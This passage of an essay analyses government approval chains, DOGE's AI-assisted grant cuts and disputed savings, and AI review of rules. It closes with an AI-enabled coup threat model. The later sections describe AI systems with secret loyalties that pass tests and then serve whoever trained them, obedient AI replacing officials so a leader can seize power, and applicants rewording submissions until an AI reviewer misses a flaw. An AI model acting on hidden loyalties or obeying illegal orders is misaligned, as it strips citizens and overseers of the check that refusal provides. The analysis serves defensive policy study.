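| Who has an adviser that raises each chance to 99 per cent | Government with 70 clearances | Rival with 20 clearances |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 per cent | 36 per cent |
| Only the first government | 49 per cent | 36 per cent |
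| Both | 49 per cent | 82 per cent |

The first government is ahead only while its rival has no adviser. If the programme takes 177 weeks and the rival gets a similar adviser after one year, the first government will have obtained about 21 of its 70 clearances by then. It could do much better with a plan that took a few weeks.

Grace also argues that until an AI project's own AI does most of the work of improving the project, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, so rivals are probably improving at a similar pace. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a team with a $1 billion budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries even if it became a thousand times as productive. This is reassuring about a small company, but less so about a large government, which starts with far more money and its own army.

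## What happens when approvals are removed or automated

A government that finds its approvals too slow can try to do without some of them, as the EDA did in Oakland. The agency's head, Eugene Foley, set up the task force outside its usual channels, and within a few months the task force had chosen the projects. Foley soon left, and the work fell to regular staff who had not shaped the programme and had plenty else to do. Pressman and Wildavsky took this as a warning that going around a bureaucracy can save time at first but lose more later, because the people who had no say in the plan often have to carry it out.

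Whether a shortcut saves time depends on how often it causes trouble. Suppose a clearance takes three weeks, and skipping it sometimes leads to a lawsuit that delays the programme for a year. Skipping it saves time on average only if the chance of a lawsuit is below 3/52, or about 6 per cent. A government that skips 20 such clearances, each with a 10 per cent chance of a lawsuit, saves 60 weeks and can expect two lawsuits. If lawsuits run one after another, the expected delay is 104 weeks, which is more than the time saved. If they all run at the same time, the expected delay is about 46 weeks, which is 14 weeks less than the time saved.

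### The Department of Government Efficiency

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was a much larger attempt to skip the usual steps. President Trump created it by executive order in January 2025, with Elon Musk as its public leader, and it replaced an office that gave federal agencies technical help. Agencies had to set up DOGE teams and consult them when reviewing contracts, grants and leases, according to GAO's *DOGE WALL OF RECEIPTS* (2026). Like the Oakland task force, DOGE didn't last long. It formally ended on July 4, 2026, but Williams (2026), in *DOGE's official July 4 expiration date leaves a lasting legacy*, dates its actual shutdown to late 2025.

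An official who wants to cancel a grant would normally read the file, find a ground that the law allows, and write reasons that a court would accept. DOGE staff worked faster than this when cancelling humanities grants. *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* (2026), from the American Historical Association, one of the plaintiffs, describes testimony and records about the staff's role. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) reports that DOGE staff described choosing cuts with the help of ChatGPT and keywords connected with diversity, equity and inclusion. In May 2026 a judge ruled the mass terminations unlawful and said that DOGE had "blatantly used" race, gender and other protected characteristics to carry them out.

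Applying one test to every grant is quick, but a single legal objection can then undo all the decisions. If officials judge 1,000 grants separately, and each decision has a 20 per cent chance of being illegal, about 200 will be open to challenge. If they use one shared test with a 20 per cent chance of being illegal, either none of the decisions will be open to challenge or all 1,000 will.

Other judges ruled against the wider administration for similar shortcuts. In June 2025, a federal judge called the government's directives for ending hundreds of medical research grants "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for decisions without adequate reasons, and ordered it to restore some of the funding (Waldman, 2025, *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration's Termination of NIH Grants Illegal*). In August, the Supreme Court let the government withhold the money while the case continued. In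 July 2026, a federal judge in Massachusetts blocked the administration from ending billions of dollars in grants just because its priorities had changed (Gillies, 2026, *Federal Judge Rules Trump Administration Can Not Terminate Billions in Federal Grants*). Two months later, judges ruled against it over cancelled teacher-training grants and withheld money for education research (Lieberman, 2026, *Trump's Education Funding Maneuvers Were Illegal, Judges Rule*).

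DOGE had shut down before any of the 2026 rulings, so the ordinary agencies had to deal with them. This fits Pressman and Wildavsky's warning, except in who is hurt by delay. Delay hurt the EDA because it wanted to build something. An administration that wants to stop something may not mind a long lawsuit, because the grant recipients are the ones waiting for money. A laboratory that gets its money back after a year may already have dismissed its staff and abandoned its experiments. Illegal cuts can therefore achieve much of their purpose even if a court later reverses them.

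DOGE put its total savings at $215 billion, or $1,335.40 per federal taxpayer. *DOGE Got Audited, and the Receipts Were a Mess* (Burgat, 2026) explains that about $110 billion of that came from contracts, grants and leases, and the rest from job cuts, changes to regulations and lower interest payments. The total is far below the $2 trillion Musk first talked about. *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline* (Mion, 2026) also concludes that DOGE fell short of its goals.

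GAO checked the $110 billion and found that DOGE had not used its own stated method for most of the contract savings. For 96 per cent of the grant savings, DOGE had published too little for the auditors to verify how it reached the figure. DOGE had also overstated the savings from leases by more than $80 million, and termination was already under way for 108 of the 264 leases on its list before DOGE existed. DOGE did not reply to GAO's questions. The auditors found potential savings in some of the contracts they examined, so the true total is unlikely to be zero, but it remains unknown.

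In the largest error that GAO describes, DOGE made a mistake Pressman and Wildavsky would have recognised: it counted its own decision as the result, although the result depended on another organisation. DOGE claimed $1.7 billion in savings from a Defense Department contract for computer services at more than 700 military medical sites. It had marked the contract for termination, but nobody then ended it, reduced its scope or cut its funding.

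DOGE's supporters can conclude instead that too many people stand between an elected president and what he promised to do. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi quote an argument that Dean Ball made shortly before he became the main drafter of the administration's AI Action Plan. As managers pass a chief executive's order down through a company, Ball wrote, "each time it loses some fidelity", whereas any number of AI agents could obey it at once. Pressman and Wildavsky's multiplication also applies inside a single organisation. If each of seven layers of management preserves 90 per cent of an order, only 48 per cent reaches the bottom. Farrell and Shalizi also quote Samuel Hammond, who favours "DOGEmaxing", in which software takes over much of the state's work and private forms of governance grow alongside it.

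Farrell and Shalizi reply that orders from the top are only a small part of how a bureaucracy coordinates its work. Officials also constantly adjust to their peers, superiors and subordinates, and a system built to pass orders down would lose those adjustments. They also recall asking someone close to DOGE whether firing so many expert staff would harm national security. The person replied that artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of the jobs anyway. Anyone who acts on such a forecast dismisses staff before knowing whether the replacement can do everything they did, including the parts that nobody had written down.

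In a harsher assessment, Schneier on Security's *AI in Government*, written in September 2025, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued that DOGE had more to do with consolidating power than with helping the public, and that it had produced little in savings and few successful examples of automation. They said it had avoided or ignored transparency and privacy requirements, that the administration had fired independent inspectors general, and that for months nobody outside could tell who was in charge of DOGE. Removing inspectors eliminates some delay, but it also removes the people most likely to notice that a claimed $1.7 billion saving never happened.

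DOGE offers little evidence to either side about whether a shorter chain of approvals helps a government build things, because it mostly stopped projects. It was in effect one more body that could refuse, with unusually wide reach, and it ended many grants as easily as HEW ended the Oakland training plan. A more direct test would be to build something, such as a hangar or a broadband network, with fewer approvals.

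### Drafting rules and approving them

DOGE also planned to use what it called an AI Deregulation Decision Tool to eliminate about half of a catalogue of nearly 200,000 federal rules. Schneier and Sanders note similar proposals in Ohio, Virginia and the US Congress.

An AI can draft the repeal of a rule in minutes, but before a federal agency can repeal the rule, it generally has to publish a proposal, take public comments, answer the serious objections and give reasons that will hold up in court. If officials spent four hours checking each of 100,000 drafts, that would take 400,000 hours, or about a year's work for 200 people, which the federal government could manage. But if one repeal in a hundred led to a lawsuit, the government's lawyers would have 1,000 new cases to defend.

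Faster drafting can make approval slower. If a legal office can review 50 drafts a year and AI raises the number it receives from 50 to 200, 150 drafts will be waiting after a year, and the last of them will wait three years. The agency can hire more reviewers, let reviewers read less carefully, or give the reviewing to an AI. A manager with a three-year backlog and no money to hire will probably find the last option attractive.

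How much time AI saves therefore depends on what the time was spent on. Ireland had people go through its old statutes and remove outdated ones. Few would defend a forgotten law from centuries ago, so most of the time there goes into finding the law and checking that nothing depends on it. Schneier and Sanders think AI is well suited to such analysis. When a rule has defenders, most of the time goes into arguing over it, and a faster first draft does not settle the argument. Schneier and Sanders add that the people behind the American proposals want deregulation for its own sake, and that an AI working for them should not be regarded as an objective analyst.

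Some approvals are mostly paperwork, and AI could speed these up. Schneier and Sanders give the example of Social Security disability benefits. By their figures, about 30,000 Americans die each year while waiting for a decision, and an AI could do the preliminary review of documents. This looks like a much better use of AI than mass repeal, because applicants want a faster answer, the rules for deciding already exist, and a person could still review any case where the AI recommends a refusal. Schneier and Sanders also want agencies to follow Canada and publish the details of each such use, which would let outsiders look for mistakes.

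Agencies could also use AI to summarise public comments, which would help an official who faces thousands of nearly identical letters. But one engineer's letter may point out that a proposed safety rule would make a common valve fail, and if the summary leaves that out, everyone who reads only the summary will miss it.

### What approvals are for

The engineer's letter is one reason to have so many approvals in the first place. Suppose a plan has a serious flaw, and each of ten reviewers has only a 20 per cent chance of noticing it. If they work independently, the chance that all ten miss it is

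0.8^10 ≈ 0.11

Ten reviewers who each have a 20 per cent chance of noticing the flaw therefore stop 89 per cent of such plans. If all ten ask the same AI adviser and accept its answer, and it also has a 20 per cent chance of noticing the flaw, the plan passes 80 per cent of the time, because only one review has taken place despite the ten signatures. Adding approvals stops more bad plans as well as more good ones, but only to the extent that the reviewers make up their own minds.

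The table also assumes that each reviewer, human or AI, wrongly rejects 5 per cent of sound plans.

| How the ten reviewers work | Flawed plans that pass | Sound plans that pass |
|---|---|---|
| All independently | 11 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Five independently, five relying on one AI | 26 per cent | 74 per cent |
| All relying on one AI | 80 per cent | 95 per cent |

A government might reasonably prefer the arrangement in the last row. Out of 1,000 plans, 100 of them seriously flawed, relying on one AI lets through about 316 more sound plans and 69 more flawed ones than independent review does. This is worthwhile if a flawed plan does less than about four and a half times as much harm as a sound plan does good. Most small grants would meet this condition, since a bad one wastes roughly the money spent on it. A chemical plant or a new weapon might well fail it.

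A superhuman adviser would presumably catch far more than 20 per cent of flaws. Once it catches more than 89 per cent, it does better alone than the ten people did together. At 95 per cent, 5 per cent of flawed plans get past it, and if the ten people keep checking independently, about 0.5 per cent get past everyone. But the people's mistakes would still block about 40 per cent of the sound plans. It would also be hard to keep their checks independent, because an official who knows that the AI is nearly always right has little reason to spend a day looking for something it missed. An agency could ask reviewers to record their own opinion before they see the AI's, but it would have to convince them that the effort was worthwhile.

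Applicants can exploit a shared adviser. Farrell and Shalizi warn that a language model may answer the same question very differently depending on its wording. Suppose an AI reviewer catches a flaw 95 per cent of the time, but each rewording of the application gives it a fresh chance to miss. An applicant who privately tries 20 versions on the same AI has a 64 per cent chance of finding one that passes. If every office uses that AI, the same version may then get through all of them. Persistence therefore helps bad programmes as much as it helps good ones that were unluckily refused. An agency can reduce the risk by keeping its reviewing system private or using several systems from different developers. Several systems help less if they were trained on similar material and so make the same mistakes.

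Some mistakes come from what an AI reviewer's owner wants. Farrell and Shalizi note that Chinese developers train models such as DeepSeek to avoid direct answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre. An official who relied on such a model might never learn of a problem that the model's owners found embarrassing. Farrell and Shalizi also report that the Pentagon's under secretary for research wants staff to use AI agents to check proposed actions against the national defence strategy. Such a check could quickly find an action that conflicts with the strategy, but it would not find a mistake in the strategy itself. An officer who had learned to treat the AI's approval as sufficient might stop looking for one.

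Approvals also serve purposes other than catching errors. A vote in Congress on a budget gives voters' representatives control over public money. A hearing lets the people who live beside a planned road object to it, even if the road is well designed. An AI that predicted their objections perfectly would still not have their consent, and residents may accept a decision against them more readily after a fair hearing than without one. Requiring many officials to agree also makes it harder for any one of them to take control of the government.

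### AI in place of officials

In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove the last protection against a seizure of power, which is that people can refuse to take part. Anyone who has tried to seize power has needed other people, such as soldiers to hold the streets and officials to keep payments and records going, and many attempts have failed because too many of them refused. If AI systems could do these jobs, a leader could replace those people with systems loyal only to the leader. The argument applies to established democracies as well as weak states, because democracies also depend on officials refusing plainly illegal orders.

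A leader could get enough cooperation by replacing only some officials. Suppose a president who wants to ignore an election needs cooperation in 30 of 50 important posts, and each official would independently cooperate with probability 0.4. The table shows what happens as the president fills more of the posts with AI systems that always obey.

| Posts filled by obedient AI | People who must still cooperate | Chance of success |
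|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 of 50 | 0.3 per cent |
| 10 | 20 of 40 | 13 per cent |
| 20 | 10 of 30 | 82 per cent |
| 25 | 5 of 25 | 99 per cent |

Replacing half of the officials makes an almost hopeless attempt almost certain to succeed. The numbers are invented, and real officials watch each other, so a few open refusals might encourage many more. But a government could automate posts one at a time, each for a sensible reason such as cost or speed, and pass the dangerous point without anyone deciding to.

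The result also depends on whom the AI obeys. If the 25 AI systems refuse illegal orders, the president cannot reach 30 even if all 25 people cooperate. Copies of one system will probably all make the same choice, so a country that relies on them has in effect given half its important posts to a single official. The result then depends on how developers built that system and whether anyone has tampered with it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about secret loyalties, where a system passes its tests and later serves whoever arranged its training. They recommend that developers audit their systems for such loyalties and that governments buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers.

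An AI that fills a post in this way is no longer advice-only, because it sends the payment or moves the troops itself. A leader can turn an adviser into such a system just by connecting it to the payroll, without making it any more intelligent.

Farrell and Shalizi doubt that AI could take over the trade-offs that officials have to make. They also cite Yang's study of AI used to detect dissent. A repressive state discourages people from showing their opposition, so it has little data for training an AI to predict unrest. These are good reasons to expect an automated government to work badly in some respects. Such failures would be less of an obstacle to a seizure of power, because a ruler who mainly wants to stay in office may tolerate bad schools and slow permits.

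A stronger reply is that law, courts and physical control still require people. DOGE could cancel grants in bulk, but it could not rule on whether that was legal, and the judges who ruled against it were people with their own legal authority. Data centres need technicians, who can shut them down, and weapons and buildings have guards. A leader who had automated every ministry would still have to deal with these judges, technicians and guards.

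But courts also depend on other people to carry out their orders. When a judge tells the government to restore a grant, somebody at the agency has to send the money. If an AI controls the payments and obeys only the president, the order may have no effect, even though the judge's legal powers are unchanged. So which posts people hold matters more than how many people remain in government. Suppose five of the 50 posts are essential, including command of the army and control of the treasury, and people hold all five. If each would cooperate with probability 0.4, the chance that all five do is 0.4^5, or about 1 per cent, even if AI fills the other 45 posts and always obeys. This protection fails if the president can fill the five posts with people who are sure to say yes.
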